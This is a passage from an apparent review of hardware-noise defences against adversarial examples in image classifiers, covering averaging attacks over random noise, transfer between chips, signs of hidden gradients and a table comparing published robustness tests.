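Deep networks can be less favourable to the attacker, because their gradients may vary much more than their outputs do. Islam and colleagues ran each test image 100 times and measured the variance of the class probabilities. For AlexNet at the recommended fault rate, the variance averaged 0.0068, a standard deviation of about 0.08. Averaging 25 runs would reduce that to under 0.02, so an attacker who uses scores would not need a very large number of runs. Islam and colleagues do not report the variance of the gradients, which determines how much computation EOT needs.

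An attacker may need to average over many random draws when the disturbance is stronger, as with a software defence called ME-Net. It deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues found that its outputs varied considerably between runs. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack with one draw per step left 35% accuracy, and averaging 40 draws per step reduced that to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, the figures were 50% and 32%. The same kind of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so the randomness apparently made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst examples.

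Averaging 40 draws per step over 200 steps takes 8,000 runs per image, fewer than the larger HopSkipJump budgets. On a physical chip, this may take less time than 8,000 consecutive runs. The steps must run one after another, but the runs within a step are independent, so a chip that processes images in a pipeline can overlap them. Slow noise, such as 1/f noise, would make the averaging less effective.

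The third premise is the least certain of the four. It is probably false when the noise is weak enough that single runs stay accurate, but knowing for certain would require measuring gradients on real chips.

### Surrogates, bought chips and whole product lines

Adversarial examples prepared on a fault-free network can work better against the faulty target than examples prepared on the target itself. When Islam and colleagues attacked AlexNet at the recommended fault rate, this advantage was slight for Carlini-Wagner examples but larger for HopSkipJump, where images prepared on the fault-free network reduced accuracy to 69.1%, compared with 79.6% for images prepared on the faulty one. An informed attacker can try both, so accuracy at that perturbation budget is at most 69.1%, even if the attacker never repeats a query.

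Variation between chips is a stronger argument for the defender. In the linear example, suppose that the noise of 0.02 per weight is fixed at manufacture. An attacker who measures one chip can fit the image to that chip's exact weights and lower its score by about 5.4, compared with 3 for the same budget on a chip without errors. The fixed errors make the measured chip easier to fool because they make its weights larger.

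On other chips, the same image lowers the score by only about 1.15 on average and fools roughly 20% of them. An attacker who buys 16 chips and averages their weights can fool about 80%, and one who knows the intended weights can fool 84% without having a chip. Variation therefore limits an attacker who has one chip and no knowledge of the design, but it does little against one who has the original network. This fits the finding by Lammie and colleagues that images prepared on a general model of their chip also fooled the chip itself.

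If every chip runs the same network, this variation must stay small enough to preserve accuracy, as with fresh noise. The undervolted FPGA avoids this limit because each device fine-tunes its own copy of the network to its own errors. An attacker who buys a second device gets different weights as well as different errors, so averaging over several devices might work less well.

Majumdar and colleagues tested their detector on images prepared on another simulated device, and it caught most of them. All the images fooled the unprotected network. The paper does not report whether they also escaped detection on the device used to prepare them, so the result could mean either that attacks do not carry over between devices or that this attack failed even on the original device. A more direct attack would look for an image that gets the same wrong label in both of the detector's runs, averaging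 over the errors of several devices.

### What a sufficient test requires

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
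- Raising the perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

They caution that these signs may not identify every case, so a defence that shows none of them could still be hiding gradients.

The undervolted processor shows the second sign, as Islam and colleagues noticed, and seems to show the fifth as well. Under the L∞ form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, LeNet-5 with faults kept about 78% accuracy as the budget grew, even at 0.4, where the fault-free network was almost always wrong. The tests went up to a budget of 1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier can get more than about 10% of those right. Accuracy may have stayed level because the attack looks for the smallest change that works, so a larger budget would make no difference to it. Whatever the reason, the curve does not show how accurate the network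 would be against an attacker who used the whole budget.

Tramèr and colleagues found the third sign in a detector of altered speech recordings. Its designers had attacked it with no limit on the distortion and still failed on some recordings. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler loss function and succeeded on every recording, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for a system without the detector. The informed attack on DNNShield shows the same sign at its strongest setting. It penalised large changes but set no fixed limit on them, and it still often failed to fool even the unprotected network.

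An attacker who averages over the randomness also has to do so at the right point in the attack. Mixup Inference, another software defence, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs. Its designers tested it by running several complete attacks and averaging the resulting changes, which left about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging failed attacks in this way usually produces another failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends at every step of a single attack, so that each step followed a steadier gradient. This reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network with no defence.

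There was already a hint of this in the designers' results. An attack that ignored the defence left the network with 63.4% accuracy, and their informed attack did not do much better. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the two attacks gave nearly the same result.

The right number of draws depends on the chip. A tester can start with one draw per step, then try 4, 16 and 64, and continue until accuracy stops falling. The tester also needs to vary the number of steps in this way, because many small steps can average out some of the noise. With 1,000 images and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a small difference between two settings does not show that the attack is still improving.

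A tester who picks the best of 20 candidate images should score it on different runs from those used to choose it, because it may have done best only by chance. In the randomised-feature work, an attack counts as successful if the image fools the classifier on most runs. That measure suits a system that takes a majority vote over several runs. Average accuracy is a better measure if the system accepts the result of a single run.

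Standard software does not handle all of this. Both Islam and colleagues and Lammie and colleagues used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks, with default settings for at least some of the attacks. Those defaults may not suit a noisy chip. Lammie and colleagues did adapt their measurements to the hardware by alternating clean and altered images, so that drift affected both equally.

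Finally, outside researchers need access to a defence to test it. Every defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke came with source code, either public or on request. A physical chip is harder to share, but its designers could release the trained weights, recordings of the noise and a simulator with a fixed seed, so that others can repeat each run exactly. The simulator has to match the chip, and simulations can be inaccurate. For example, the graphics card that Omidi and colleagues undervolted made much milder errors than earlier studies had simulated. Attacks developed on the simulator should therefore get a final test on the hardware.

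### How the published tests compare

The table lists the main robustness tests of the hardware defences described so far. "Unknown" means the paper does not report that detail, and "none known" means no other group appears to have published a test of the same defence.

| Defence | Noise in the tests | Most informed attacker | Averaging over the noise | Data | Independent re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
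| Guesmi and colleagues, approximate multiplier | Simulated, deterministic | Full access, two attacks on some digits | Not needed | Digits, CIFAR-10 | Partial, with other multipliers |
| Fu and colleagues, random precision | Simulated, fresh choice of precision | Knows the network and every precision | Yes, over all precisions | CIFAR-10 | Yes, on ImageNet |
| Islam and colleagues, undervolted processor | Simulated from measured faults | Knows the network, attacks it with faults on | Unknown | Digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | None known |
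| Islam and colleagues, malware detector | Simulated | Queries only, in some cases with the detector's training programs | Unknown | 3,600 programs | None known |
| Majumdar and colleagues, undervolted FPGA | Injected errors, fixed for each device | Knows the network and owns another device | Noise added during the attack, number of draws unknown | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | None known |
| Omidi and colleagues, undervolted training | Physical in training, none at inference | Knows the trained network | Not needed | Digits, CIFAR-10 | None known |
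| Samavatian and colleagues, DNNShield | Random draws made in software | Knows the network and the defence | Yes, number of draws unknown | ImageNet | None known |
| Roy and colleagues, memristor crossbar | Simulated, deterministic | Has a matching crossbar model | Not needed | CIFAR-10 | Similar simulations only |
| Lammie and colleagues, IBM analogue chip | Physical, fresh and fixed | Has the chip and its internal values | When fitting weights; unknown for repeated runs | CIFAR-10 on the chip | None known |
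| Cappelli and colleagues, optical matrix | Physical and simulated, fixed | Knows everything except the matrix | Not needed | CIFAR-10 | None known |

No row in the table combines fresh physical noise at inference with an attack reported to average over repeated runs. The IBM chip comes closest, and testing it against such an attack would modestly extend an experiment that Lammie and colleagues have already run. With their 1,000 test images, 100 steps and 16 draws per step, the test would take 1.6 million runs of a small network.
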